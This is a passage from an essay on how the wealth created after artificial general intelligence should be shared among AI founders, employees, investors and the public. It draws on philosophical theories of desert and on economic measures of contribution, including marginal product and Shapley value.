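# What AI developers and investors deserve from the wealth created after artificial general intelligence

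## What is being divided and who claims more of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the economically valuable work that people can do. If anyone builds it, the world could become much richer, and most of the new income could go to whoever owns the machines. Some people think the developers and investors who made AGI possible should begin the AGI era with more than everyone else. Others reply that AGI draws on data, science and infrastructure from all of humanity, so most of what it produces belongs to everyone.

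The argument centers on a small number of companies. In *Collective ownership of AI*, the political scientist Furendal (2024) describes a "private ownership model" in which boards, managers, engineers and, formally, shareholders decide what kind of AI to build, and the revenue goes to the companies and their often wealthy founders. When Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, its seven founders were left with about $20 billion each on paper, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Those shares are ordinary property under today's law. Nobody has yet decided that today's property rules should carry over after AGI, but if they do, shares like these could become claims on a sizable part of what the world produces.

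### One year's surplus

The surplus is the value AGI creates beyond the cost of its inputs, including gains to users as well as profits. If a hospital pays $1 million for an AI service it would have paid $3 million for, it is $2 million better off, though that gain doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

In a hypothetical year, users are willing to pay up to $1,000 billion for the AI services they use but actually pay $500 billion.

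| Where the $1,000 billion goes | Amount | Cost or surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Gains to users, who pay less than the services are worth to them | $500 billion | Surplus |
| Electricity, materials and worn-out chips | $100 billion | Cost |
| Wages | $100 billion | $60 billion cost, $40 billion surplus |
| Normal return on capital | $100 billion | Cost |
| Excess profit | $200 billion | Surplus |

The distinction between the last two rows comes from public finance. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, define the normal return as the risk-adjusted return needed to bring about a particular investment. Anything above it is excess profit, which economists call rent. Wages need to be split the same way. The table assumes that staff would have taken their jobs for $60 billion in all, so the other $40 billion of their pay is surplus. That brings the total surplus to $740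 billion.

The open dispute is over the $240 billion in excess profit and extra pay. Few people object to paying for electricity, or to paying investors enough to get them to invest. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a tax on excess profit would not deter investors, who by definition would have invested for less. They also warn that excess profit is hard to identify in practice, because a very high return may be fair payment for a risk that turned out well.

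The users' $500 billion gain depends on competition among the companies. If competition weakened and the companies raised their prices until users paid $700 billion for the same services, excess profit would double to $400 billion and users' gains would fall to $300 billion, even though nobody had made anything new. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues more generally that higher output per worker can lead to higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours or more profit, depending on competition, ownership, taxes and workers' bargaining power. A company that uses its profit to measure its contribution may therefore be counting its market power as well.

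All of that concerns a single year, but a share in a company is a claim on its profits in every later year too, so the dispute is about ownership as well as income. A founding share is the portion of resources a person or group holds when the rules of a post-AGI order are first set. The holder's portion of the money can differ from their portion of the control. For example, Anthropic's founders own a minority of the company but have 50.1% of the shareholder votes, while Amazon and Google together own 28% and have no votes.

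### The claimants

The term "the AI companies" groups together people whose claims rest on quite different grounds. Anthropic is a convenient example because its share sale made the holdings public.

Anthropic's founders can argue that the company would not exist without them. Each of the seven holds between 237 million and 241 million shares. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) attributes this near-equality to a philosophy of pay parity, which would give them equal shares even if their contributions differed. All seven have pledged 80% of their personal stakes to philanthropy, though the pledges are not legally binding. The pledges are some evidence of how the founders will use their fortunes, but not of whether they deserved them.

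Employees can base their claim on the work they did. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and staff held around 1.8 billion stock options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported that the average fixed price was $2.91, compared with $83 in the public offering. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, quotes an estimate that at a hypothetical company value of $2 trillion, people who joined in 2024 would each hold $200 million to $300 million, and people who joined in 2026 would each hold $10 million to $20 million. One engineer could therefore hold ten times as much as another doing the same work today because the first joined two years earlier. Some of that gap may reward earlier work or willingness to join a less certain company, but some of it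 is surely due to timing.

Early and late investors differ even more. In the online discussion of *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom's proposal that publicly traded companies develop AGI, one commenter recalls declining to invest in Anthropic's initial round, which valued the company at $1 billion. In March 2025, the venture firm Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round that valued the company at $61.5 billion. A group of large companies then bought $26 billion of shares at the public offering price, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a dollar invested in the initial round had grown some 1,500 times by the offering, a dollar from Lightspeed's round about 24 times, and a dollar from the last group not at all. The early investors put in small sums when failure was likely, while the late ones supplied the billions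 that pay for computing power. Whether early investors deserve so much more per dollar depends on whether reward should follow risk or the amount supplied. People who defend "investors" in general seldom say which they mean.

Chip and cloud suppliers have the most complicated position. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell rival models of their own. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the two companies had invested roughly $51 billion combined and had a paper gain of about $260 billion at the offering price. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. A supplier that is paid in full has no further claim as a supplier. If Amazon and Google deserve the $260 billion,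 they must therefore deserve it as investors, and Anthropic's need for their chips doesn't strengthen their claim unless they charged too little for them.

### Four reasons for giving someone more

Suppose a claimant asks for a larger share. The reason could be any of four kinds, and they support different amounts for different people.

Desert is a moral claim to a reward because of something the claimant did or is. A researcher who finds the training method that turns a mediocre system into AGI has such a claim, if anyone does, even if her employer never promised her a bonus. Entitlement is a claim based on rules, contracts or property titles, whether or not the holding is deserved. An office manager who joined the same lab early is entitled to buy shares at $2.91 if his contract allows it, even if he did his job poorly.

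Arguments from incentive justify a reward by its future effects. If a lab cannot build its next data center unless investors expect a tenfold return, that is a reason to let them have one, even if they inherited their money and know nothing about machine learning. Arguments from need depend on how a person is faring. A translator who has lost her work to AI and has no savings can ask for support without having contributed anything to AGI. Developers sometimes appeal to need too. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval, and mentioned the instability that AI could bring to many workers as one thing the fund might address.

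We can tell these reasons apart by asking what would defeat each one. The researcher's claim of desert fails if a colleague made the discovery. That wouldn't affect the office manager's entitlement, which fails only if the contract is void or the rules behind it are unjust. An incentive claim fails if the investors would have paid for the data center anyway, and a claim of need fails once the translator has enough to live on. The reasons can also support different sums. It might take $5 million to keep the researcher from leaving for a competitor, but that figure is very little evidence of what she deserves.

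People who argue about this in public move from one reason to another, often within a paragraph, as they did in the discussion of Bostrom's proposal. The commenter who had declined to invest objected to a windfall for founders and early investors because, in the commenter's view, they had raised the risk that AI destroys humanity. This argument appeals to desert, since it assumes that a harmful contribution earns no reward. One reply appealed to entitlement. People had invested time and money under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterward, and their conduct should be judged through praise and blame. Another reply returned to desert, citing the rare skill of people at the leading labs and the value they create, then appealed to what a competitive labor market pays and to rising share prices as the standard reward for backing a useful service.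 Its writer also suspected that wealth was more a side effect than a motive for such people, which weakens the incentive case, but added that they would otherwise get rich at a hedge fund or a startup, which partly restores it.

The entitlement reply is coherent. It amounts to the view that people should be praised according to what they deserve but receive money according to the rules. But anyone who takes that view can no longer cite the founders' achievements as a reason to give them a larger share, and the developers' side would find that argument awkward to give up.

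Claims on behalf of the public also shift from contribution to entitlement. The title of Hale (2026), *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the American public to own half of the AI companies. Theft requires a prior owner, so the word "stolen" makes this a claim of entitlement. People contributed to AI because their writing helped to train it, but a person can contribute to something without ever having owned it.

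Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, on grounds that include human rights, luck of birth and shared knowledge. They accept that people who contribute more, or who use effort and skill successfully, may have a claim to more, but they reject any claim to exclusive benefit. They give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations while women and infants died in difficult births. The Chamberlens deserved something for the invention, but it is hard to believe they deserved sole use of it when others were dying without it. If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, the builders of AGI have no claim to all the wealth it creates, and the remaining disagreement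 is about how much more than others they should get.

### Why a founding is a special case

People who want a larger share of wealth usually argue within settled rules of contract, patent and tax. When a new order is being founded, those rules are themselves in question. Saying "I own these shares" doesn't justify the claim, because the question is whether that kind of ownership should carry over. People do plan around existing rules, and a state that cancels old titles as soon as they become valuable will find few investors the next time it needs them. That is a reason to give old titles some weight in the new rules, but how much still has to be decided. Leaving every title as it stands is one possible founding rule, and it needs a defense like any other.

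These shares of wealth may also last. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sets out an argument for this. In this argument, AI does all the work, including starting companies, so nobody can rise by working. Everyone also has about equally good AI investment advice, so everyone earns the same rate of return and shares stay fixed. For example, if one group starts with 10% of all wealth and every fortune grows by 30% a year, after ten years everyone is almost fourteen times richer and the group still has 10%. This result depends on everyone saving at the same rate. If the group spends half of its returns each year and the others spend nothing, its share falls to about 3% over the same decade. Taxes and gifts could also change the shares, so they would only tend to stay fixed.

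Writers disagree about how likely anyone is to use such taxes. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* treats radical equalizing measures as unlikely and warns that present imbalances of power could grow and then become permanent. Paul Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, considers it plausible but very far from certain that the distribution of influence will become fixed. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, call one version of the worry perhaps too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly, and no law of nature prevents them from continuing. An unequal initial division might therefore be corrected later. But Trammell and Ho also expect that the politically feasible options may at some point begin to shrink, and they understand why someone might want a stronger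 guarantee than payments that last only while the wealthy keep cooperating. Control over capital might provide one, though they leave open how much weight that should carry. A developer who asks for a larger initial share is asking for whatever security and influence ownership brings, as well as the money.

Developers have begun to propose founding rules of their own. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has called for a Public Wealth Fund for every citizen, including people with no money in financial markets, as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes. A proposal like that settles who gets a stake. It leaves open how large the builders' own stake should be, and to judge that, someone has to answer a series of questions in order, since each answer feeds the next:

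1. What makes a reward deserved: contribution, effort, sacrifice or something else?
2. By that standard, how much did the developers and investors do, and how much would have happened without them?
3. How much came from public data, research and infrastructure, and does using what everyone shares create a debt?
4. What return did the investors need for the risk they took, judged from the day they took it?
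5. What founding share, in money and in control, does the resulting reward convert into?

Profit caps, promises made in advance, public shareholdings and taxes are ways of carrying out a decision about who deserves what, so they come after that decision. Anyone who starts with one of them, such as a 50% public stake, has picked the number before giving a reason for it.

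## Choosing the ground on which a reward is deserved

The philosopher Joel Feinberg's essay "Justice and Personal Desert" divides a claim that someone deserves something into three parts: the person, the reward, and the ground, which is the fact that makes the reward fitting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual formula as "S deserves M in virtue of B". One of Feinberg's examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a student who deserves a high grade because of what the student wrote. Anyone who claims that AI founders deserve more than other people should therefore be able to say on what ground.

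The ground on which a person deserves a reward has to be a fact about that person. Thomas Mulligan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, calls this the aboutness principle in *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?* (2018). In his example, Lane can't deserve a scholarship on the basis of her sister's grades. The principle rules out some common arguments about AI. A shareholder can't deserve a fortune on the basis of the engineers' brilliance. The shareholder's claim has to rest on something they did themselves, such as saving the money, picking the lab or bearing the risk.

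Suppose a hypothetical lab has just built AGI. Its founder holds shares worth $20 billion, and one of its engineers earns $5 million a year. An investor put in $100,000 at the start, did nothing more, and now holds shares worth $150 million. Each could base a claim on contribution, effort or sacrifice, and the choice greatly affects how much each could claim.

### Contribution

Contribution is the most popular ground among philosophers who think people can deserve their incomes. David Miller holds that people deserve rewards for what they achieve by supplying goods and services that others want. He thinks effort and talent matter only because they affect how much a person achieves.

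In *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, Mulligan (2018) offers two arguments for a similar view. The first comes from Aristotle, who thought the best flute player should get the best flute because flutes are for playing well. If the point of economic life is to make us collectively richer, its rewards should go to the people who do most to make us richer. The second is that most people already think this way. Research suggests that people across cultures and political camps want rewards from a joint project to match contributions. If neighbors share a garden and Tyler spends all summer weeding a plot where nobody planted anything, he doesn't earn extra vegetables, because his work added nothing to the harvest.

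The second argument is weaker for AI fortunes than for gardens. People form their sense of fair shares in families, teams and offices, where one person may do two or three times as much as another. It isn't obvious that this sense still applies when one person claims thousands of times as much as another.

Mulligan also adds a condition to Miller's account, that the contribution has to come from merit. He imagines two companies that buy oil each month. One chief executive studies the market, consults experts and buys the best amount. The other spends all the company's cash on oil on a whim. A freak earthquake then sends prices soaring, and the careful executive's company closes while the reckless one's prospers. The reckless executive did contribute, since nobody else bought the oil, but Mulligan thinks only the careful executive deserves his pay.

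This is awkward because the careful executive contributed nothing. Mulligan concedes that contribution may not be strictly necessary for desert, and treats contribution as the best practical evidence of someone's ability to contribute. But suppose a rival lab did everything right and lost the race to AGI by a month because a fire destroyed its chips. On the merit view, the rival's founder would deserve about as much as our founder. Anyone who thinks the winner deserves far more has to accept that luck can affect what people deserve.

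Merit also limits what people deserve for being slightly better than everyone else. Mulligan gives the examples of singers and baseball players. The average major league player earns about $5 million a year, while many players one level down earn less than a poverty-level wage. Nobody thinks the major league players are a hundred times better, but fans everywhere can watch them, so a small edge in skill earns them far more. Mulligan would let a star keep a premium in proportion to the difference in ability. He regards the rest as rent, since the star would play for much less.

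The engineer is in the same position as the baseball player. If a colleague who is 90% as good earns $1 million, pay in proportion to ability would give the engineer about $1.1 million, not $5 million. Miller's version is more favorable to the engineer, because a small edge in skill might be what got the lab to AGI first, in which case the contribution was large. The founder can also deserve more without the merit condition. Under that condition, she can still deserve a great deal for good judgment that few others showed, but not for the part of her fortune that comes from market power or a lucky guess.

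For Mulligan, whether investors deserve their returns depends on whether they deserve the money they invested. On his view, someone who earns $100,000 and puts it in the bank for $4,000 a year in interest deserves the interest too, because the saver is still contributing by helping others produce things. But he thinks nobody deserves an inheritance, or the income from one. In *Giving Capitalists Their Due*, Kershnar (2005) defends investors more broadly, arguing that capitalists deserve both their profits and their losses because of what they contribute to the general welfare.

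Both arguments show that an investor can deserve something without working, but neither shows that an investor who put in $100,000 deserves $150 million. If other investors were waiting to put in the same amount on the same terms, this investor's contribution was small, however well the lab did afterward.

### Effort

Mulligan cites two philosophers, Wojciech Sadurski and Heather Milne, who defend effort as the ground on which people deserve rewards. Sadurski thinks people can deserve things only on grounds they control. Nobody chooses to be born with a gift for mathematics or controls whether a chip factory burns down, but most of us have some say over how hard we work.

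Defenders of effort must add that the work has to be useful, since otherwise Tyler would deserve the vegetables. Sadurski accepts this. A more serious objection is that people often work hard now so that they can work less later. Suppose one programmer spends three years learning to do in an hour what takes another programmer a week. If we pay for effort alone, the trained programmer earns less for the same job because of the training. We could count the three years as well, but then someone would have to add up each person's lifetime of effort before setting a wage.

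Effort can't justify an AI fortune, even when counted generously. A nurse who earns $90,000 a year for forty years makes $3.6 million. The founder's $20 billion is more than 5,000 times that, and the founder did not work 5,000 times as hard. By this standard, the engineer would deserve about what anyone deserves for equally long and demanding hours, perhaps with something extra for years of training. The passive investor, who spent an afternoon reading a pitch, would deserve close to nothing.

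### Compensation for sacrifice

On the third view, income compensates people for what they give up to work. Mulligan names James Dick and Julian Lamont among its defenders. If a job requires years of expensive education, or is dirty or dangerous, the people who do it should earn more, because otherwise they would be worse off than people who never took on those burdens. Lamont concludes that people don't deserve rent, since it doesn't compensate anyone for a burden.

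Mulligan objects that some burdens shouldn't count, since a racist who suffers from having to work alongside Black colleagues doesn't deserve a bonus. Mulligan also suspects that compensation belongs to theories of equality and has little to do with desert, because it restores people to the level of others rather than rewarding what they achieved. Defenders could answer the first objection by counting only burdens that a reasonable person would bear. I don't see how they could fully answer his second objection, but a developer who lost by building AGI would still have a claim to be compensated, even if that claim isn't one of desert.

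For AI workers, the difficult cost to assess is the pay they turned down. Suppose our engineer would do the job for $1 million and has no other offer. Then $4 million of the $5 million salary is rent. If a rival lab offers $4.9 million, staying means giving up that amount, so only $100,000 of the salary is rent, even though the engineer, the work and the pay are the same. If offers from rival labs count as sacrifices, a bidding war turns undeserved pay into deserved pay, which looks wrong. Comparing the salary with what the engineer could earn outside the industry would avoid this, but it would also imply that a researcher who could get rich at a hedge fund deserves more than a colleague who would otherwise teach, for the same work, which seems odd.

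Compensation is close to what economists call a normal return. In the hypothetical year described earlier, staff and investors would deserve the $160 billion it took to get them to work and invest, and none of the disputed $240 billion. The founder would get back the salary she gave up, plus something for the strain and the risk. The investor would get back the $100,000, plus a payment for waiting and for the chance of losing it. The right size for that payment depends on the odds at the time of the investment, and for a very risky lab it could be many times the stake.

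### The general case for high incomes

Effort and sacrifice justify only modest rewards, so anyone who thinks AI developers deserve their fortunes has to rely on contribution. The best general argument of this kind comes from the Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw, who calls it the Just Deserts Theory in *Spreading the Wealth Around* (2010). According to this theory, people who contribute more to society deserve correspondingly higher incomes because the money is rightfully theirs, and not only because it gives them a reason to work.

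Mankiw came to this view partly because he thinks the usual alternative has absurd implications. Economists who study taxation often assume that the government should maximize total well-being. This implies a tax on height, because tall people earn more on average and nobody can avoid the tax by working less. Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl calculated that a tall person making $50,000 should pay about $4,500 more in tax than a short person with the same income. Most people recoil from the idea, which suggests to Mankiw that they care about more than total well-being.

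Mankiw also notes that people object to executives who fill the board with friends and to bankers who collect bonuses after a government bailout, but few object to the millions that J.K. Rowling made from Harry Potter or that Steve Jobs made from the iPod. In a perfectly competitive market, each contributor's pay equals the value of their marginal product, the output that would disappear without them. Mankiw concludes that everyone in such a market receives their just deserts.

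AI founders fit this picture better than most rich people do. The economist Robert Solow objected that Mankiw writes as if the top 1% were mainly innovators like Jobs. Solow says in *Greg Mankiw and the One Percent* that there would be less alarm about top incomes if they were. His objection is fair for the top 1%, but much less so for someone who founded a lab that built AGI. Customers buy the lab's services voluntarily and, in the hypothetical year above, end up $500 billion better off. The objection applies more to the passive investor, who invented nothing.

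Mankiw qualifies this view, and a developer who accepts his Just Deserts Theory also accepts the payments it requires. He says that people who earn money partly by harming bystanders get more than they contributed, and should pay a corrective tax. A lab that endangers the public would owe such a tax. He also wants the people who benefit from basic research to help pay for it, and those who benefit most from public goods, such as courts and police, to cover more of their cost.

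The theory also depends heavily on competition, as Mankiw's second argument for it shows. He imagines that any group may leave society and live on its own if it could do better. A division of income is stable only if no group wants to leave. With very many people, the only stable divisions are those that competitive markets produce, so Mankiw infers that those divisions give people what they deserve.

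The result is different with only a few labs. Suppose a lab could produce $2 billion of value alone, the rest of society could produce $10 billion without it, and together they produce $20 billion. Any division that gives the lab between $2 billion and $10 billion is stable. If a second, equally good lab enters, it raises the total by only the $2 billion it could produce alone. If either lab then asks for more than $2 billion, everyone else can do better by dropping it and working with the other, so each lab gets $2 billion and the rest of society gets $18 billion.

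The first lab's deserved income has fallen from as much as $10 billion to $2 billion because a competitor appeared. Mankiw could reply that the first lab contributes less once somebody else can do the job. That reply is consistent, but a lab that accepts it can take credit for the whole difference between a world with AGI and one without it only if nobody else would have built AGI.

Baumann (2014), in *Defending the One Percent?*, raises three further problems for Mankiw: which criteria to use, how to measure contributions, and how to convert desert into money. He calls the last one the missing desert function. Even if everyone agreed that the founder had contributed a hundred times as much as the engineer, it wouldn't follow that the founder should have a hundred times as much money, since the fitting reward might grow more slowly than the contribution or take the form of honor.

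### Talents that nobody earned

John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* set the terms of much later debate, doubted that anyone deserves the things that make them productive. We don't deserve our natural gifts or the families we are born into, and even the character that lets us work hard owes a lot to our upbringing. Rawls's exact view is hard to pin down. Mulligan sets out the argument that philosophers most often attribute to him:

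1. A person deserves a reward on some ground only if the person also deserves that ground.
2. Nobody deserves anything that originates in fortunate family or social circumstances.
3. Every supposed ground of desert originates in such circumstances.

If all three are true, nobody deserves anything. The founder's good schools, quick mind and willingness to work eighty-hour weeks would not be grounds for deserving a reward, and neither would the nurse's dedication.

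Alan Zaitchik thinks this argument must be wrong somewhere, because it implies that you don't deserve a slice of an apple pie you baked, when surely you do. Mulligan adds that the word "originates" is ambiguous. If it means "originates wholly", the third premise is false, because you also decided to bake. If it means "originates partly", the second premise is far too strong, because having a friend with an apple tree doesn't remove your claim to the pie. The most plausible version of Rawls's objection is therefore that luck weakens a claim in proportion to its role.

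Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, rejected the first premise, arguing that the grounds of desert need not themselves be deserved at every level. George Sher similarly argued that the chain of justification can stop at a trait such as effort, because people don't differ so much in it that the less gifted have no chance to achieve things. This is a good reply for effort, but a much weaker one for rare talent. Mulligan mentions the mathematician Terence Tao, who at seven was better at mathematics than most adults. If building AGI takes that kind of ability, most people never had a chance to make the contribution, however hard they tried.

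Nozick also complained that Rawls leaves too little room for people's own choices. *Desert (philosophy)* quotes Nozick's warning that it is risky for a theory meant to support people's dignity to explain everything noteworthy about them by outside causes.

Mulligan argues more boldly that our genes aren't a matter of luck at all, because nobody could have had different biological parents, and so different genes, and still been the same person. I find this unconvincing. A child with a severe inherited disease couldn't have had other genes either, and we don't conclude that the child has no claim to help. Even if the founder couldn't have had other genes, we can still ask why those genes should bring in $20 billion.

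Social advantages are easier to deal with. Mulligan agrees with Rawls that they undermine desert, and concludes that people can deserve economic rewards only where opportunity is roughly equal. A runner who wins because someone hobbled the others before the start has little or no claim to the medal. By Mulligan's figures, the United States is far from equal opportunity. On a scale from about 0 to 1 that measures how closely people's incomes follow their parents', it scores about 0.6, while Canada, Finland and Denmark score about 0.2. The requirement of roughly equal opportunity especially weakens early investors' claims. Anthropic, for example, was private in its early years, so most people could not have invested at the start even if they had seen what was coming.

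Nozick's other answer to Rawls doesn't rely on desert at all. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the example of Smith, who is stronger and better looking than Jones. Smith doesn't deserve these advantages, but having them doesn't violate Jones's rights, so Smith is entitled to them and to whatever comes from them without violating anyone's rights. For Nozick, such entitlements don't depend on what a government decides, so a developer could invoke them even at a founding. The developer would have to show that the fortune arose without violating anyone's rights, including those of the people whose work the model was trained on.

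### Demand and luck

While Rawls's doubts concern what people bring to the market, the economists Frank Knight and Friedrich Hayek had doubts about how the market values it. Behrle's *Desert and Economic Interdependence* lists both among the writers who appeal to the fact that workers don't fully control how much they contribute. Knight, in "The Ethics of Competition" (1923), thought that people owe their productive capacity to inheritance, luck and effort, probably in that order of importance. Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), pointed out that people can do little about whether their special talents are common or rare.

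Demand is also outside a person's control. If two equally gifted researchers spend their careers on neural networks, but one retires in 1995 and the other starts in 2015, the second may earn a hundred times as much because chips got faster and investors got interested. Those changes are not facts about either researcher, so by the aboutness principle it is hard to see how they could make one more deserving.

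Mulligan answers this objection with the example of curling. The sport is arbitrary, and nobody had to invent it, but the best team at the Olympics still deserves the gold medal. In the same way, people can deserve a reward for being good at what others happen to want. The analogy works for deciding who comes first, but most of the dispute about AI is over the size of the prize. The analogy can't settle that, because an Olympic medal is worth about the same whichever sport it is for.

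Brouwer and Mulligan criticize luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck and not choice. One of their complaints is that it fails to reward people justly for social contributions that arose from "brute luck", meaning luck they did not gamble on. This seems to conflict with Mulligan's verdict on the reckless oil buyer. The natural way to reconcile the two claims is to say that people can deserve credit for what they achieve through lucky talents, such as a founder's cleverness, but not for luck unrelated to their abilities, such as being in the right city when the money arrived.

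Hayek thought markets should pay people for the value of their services to others, whether or not they deserved it, because no authority could judge everyone's merit and a free society shouldn't let one try. He wasn't arguing for redistribution, and his view is a serious defense of high AI incomes, though not one based on desert.

### Desert before there are rules

All these arguments assume that people can deserve things regardless of the rules. In Mulligan's persuasive example, an executive signs a contract to run a company for a year for €50 million, then becomes a lazy drunkard and bankrupts it. The contract entitles him to the money, but he doesn't deserve it, and the company should have written a better contract. Philosophers call this kind of desert pre-institutional because it exists before the rules and can be used to criticize them.

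Rawls took the opposite view about economic rewards. He thought that people who do what just rules encourage have a claim to what those rules promised, and that there is no earlier standard of desert that the rules must match. Similarly, a footballer who scores deserves the goal because the rules of football award it, and before those rules existed there was no number of points that a goal deserved.

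In ordinary disputes over pay, the two camps often reach the same answer, since both can say that a worker who did the job should get the promised wage. They disagree at a founding, when the rules themselves are being chosen. If Rawls is right, developers can't use desert to argue for one set of rules over another, because the rules have to come first. If Mulligan is right, a developer's claim still stands after the old rules end, and so does the public's complaint that some developers got more than they deserved under them.

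Contribution is a problematic ground for pre-institutional desert. *A circularity in Just Deserts* (Bruenig, 2013) points out that what people contribute depends partly on the economic institutions around them, so it is circular to use their contributions to justify those institutions. Suppose a lab can sell its model for $100 billion if the law lets it keep the design secret for twenty years, and for $10 billion if it must share the design after one year. If we measure the lab's contribution by what it earns, the lab deserves $100 billion under the first law and $10 billion under the second, even though the engineering is the same. We therefore can't use either figure to decide which law to pass.

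We could measure contribution by something other than earnings, such as how much people gain. But economists usually measure gains by what people are willing to pay, and Behrle notes that poorer people are willing to pay less even for things they value just as much. An AI doctor for a poor village might therefore count as a smaller contribution than an AI that picks wine for billionaires. A society that is about to decide how much money everyone starts with can't take buyers' existing wealth for granted when working out who deserves what.

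That leaves measures that don't depend on prices, such as lives saved, diseases cured or hours of drudgery removed. These can show that the founder of a lab that cured cancer did more good than the founder of one that sold advertisements, but not that curing cancer is worth 2% of the world's wealth rather than 0.02%. I think Mulligan is right that some desert exists before institutions, since the drunken executive plainly doesn't deserve his €50 million. But it seems able to do little more than rank people and rule out some extreme results. A developer who wants a specific share needs a further argument for that number.

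### How the claimants fare

The three people at the hypothetical lab have quite different interests in which ground we choose.

| Claimant | Contribution, with merit | Effort | Compensation for sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with $20 billion in shares | Could deserve a fortune if AGI would have come much later without her, but not the part due to market power or luck | A few million dollars at most | Salary given up, plus something for strain and risk |
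| Engineer on $5 million a year | More than weaker colleagues, in proportion to ability | About the same as others who work as hard | Cost of training and long hours, plus any pay given up that we decide to count |
| Passive investor with $150 million from savings | A return on the savings, limited if others would have invested instead | Almost nothing | The $100,000 back, plus payment for waiting and risk |
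| Passive investor with $150 million from an inheritance | Nothing, on Mulligan's view | Almost nothing | Same as for savings, if the loss would have been as hard to bear |

The founder should argue for contribution, ideally without Mulligan's merit condition. The investor with inherited money should argue for compensation, the only ground in the table that gives that investor anything substantial. If they make a joint claim for "the people who built AGI", their arguments weaken each other. Arguing for contribution also doesn't guarantee the founder a large sum. Mulligan has since argued, in a paper he announced in *AI distribution and Shapley value* (2026), that the income AI companies deserve is plausibly small, and Behrle argues that even large individual contributions mostly depend on what other workers do together.

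People may sometimes be allowed to keep money they don't deserve. Mulligan describes Tiffany, who receives extra income for a contribution that had nothing to do with her merit. She has no claim of justice to it, but letting her keep it may still be useful, for instance as a signal to other producers. However, she can't keep it at the expense of Zelda, who does deserve it. An AI investor in Tiffany's position might keep a fortune for the sake of future investment, provided nobody else has a better claim to it.

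## Measuring what the developers contributed

If a founder bases her claim to the wealth on her contribution, someone has to measure it. Economists usually start with her marginal product, which is the output that would be lost without her.

### Paying everyone for what they add

In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), Clark argued that frictionless free competition would give every worker and every owner of capital the amount of wealth they create. The historians Fiorito and Vatiero note that Clark, like Mankiw a century later, saw this as an ethical point as well as an economic one.

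*Economic essays*, a volume in his honor, describes his method as varying the amount of one input while holding the others constant. Imagine a bakery where 100 workers and 100 ovens make 1,000 loaves an hour. Adding one worker with the same ovens produces about 5 more loaves, and so does adding one oven with the same workers. If the bakery gives 5 loaves to each worker and 5 to the owner of each oven, it hands out exactly 1,000.

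The payments add up to the bakery's total output because it has constant returns to scale, which means that doubling the workers and ovens would double the loaves. (The numbers come from the formula 10 × √(workers × ovens).) A theorem by Leonhard Euler shows that, in any such case, the quantity of each input times its marginal product adds up to total output. If doubling every input more than doubled output, these payments would exceed what the bakery had made.

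Even with constant returns, the rule works only for small units, such as one worker in a hundred. If all the workers left, the bakery would lose all 1,000 loaves, and it would lose the same 1,000 if someone took away the ovens. By that test, the workers and the ovens together contributed 2,000 loaves. A lab that builds AGI is more like the whole workforce than like one baker, so it can't simply claim everything that would be lost without it.

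Clark's theory fits a founder badly for two other reasons. He was describing the wages and interest that would result if technology, tastes and the supply of labor and capital all stopped changing, and AGI would be an enormous change in technology. He also left the entrepreneur, who receives whatever is left over, out of his rule. An essay in *Economic essays* criticizes this as inconsistent with his general principle. A founder's shares are a claim on what is left over, so even if Clark was right, his rule supports the engineer's wage and the lender's interest much better than the founder's $20 billion.

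### When the parts add up to more than the whole

Behrle borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Northcott. One bag of Green fertilizer makes a plant grow 2 inches taller, one bag of Blue adds 4 inches, and the two together add 14. Removing Green would reduce the growth by 10 inches and removing Blue would reduce it by 12, so their marginal products total 22 inches, even though the plant grew only 14. Behrle points out that the more two things gain from being combined, the more alike their marginal products become. Used alone, Blue adds twice as much growth as Green, but its marginal product in the combination is only a fifth larger.

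AGI plausibly has the same structure. Suppose a lab, its capital and the public commons (data, published research and infrastructure) produce 100 together, but each produces nothing alone. The lab and its capital produce 10 without the commons, because they have to generate their own data and rediscover the science. The lab and the commons produce 20 without much capital, because they can train only small models. Capital and the commons produce 30 without the lab, because ordinary software companies can make some use of published methods.

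If the lab left, output would fall from 100 to 30, so the lab's marginal product is 70. The marginal product of capital is 80 and that of the commons is 90. These add up to 240, but output is only 100. The lab's founder can truthfully say that most of the output depends on the lab, but investors and the public can say the same about their own inputs.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution to this problem in 1953. His method adds contributors one at a time, rather than removing each from the finished whole, and records how much each increases the total. It then averages each contributor's increases over every possible order. The two fertilizers can be added in only two orders. Green adds 2 inches if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 6 inches. Blue's is 8 inches, and the two values add up to the full 14.

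With the lab, its capital and the commons, there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Lab adds | Capital adds | Commons adds |
|---|---|---|---|
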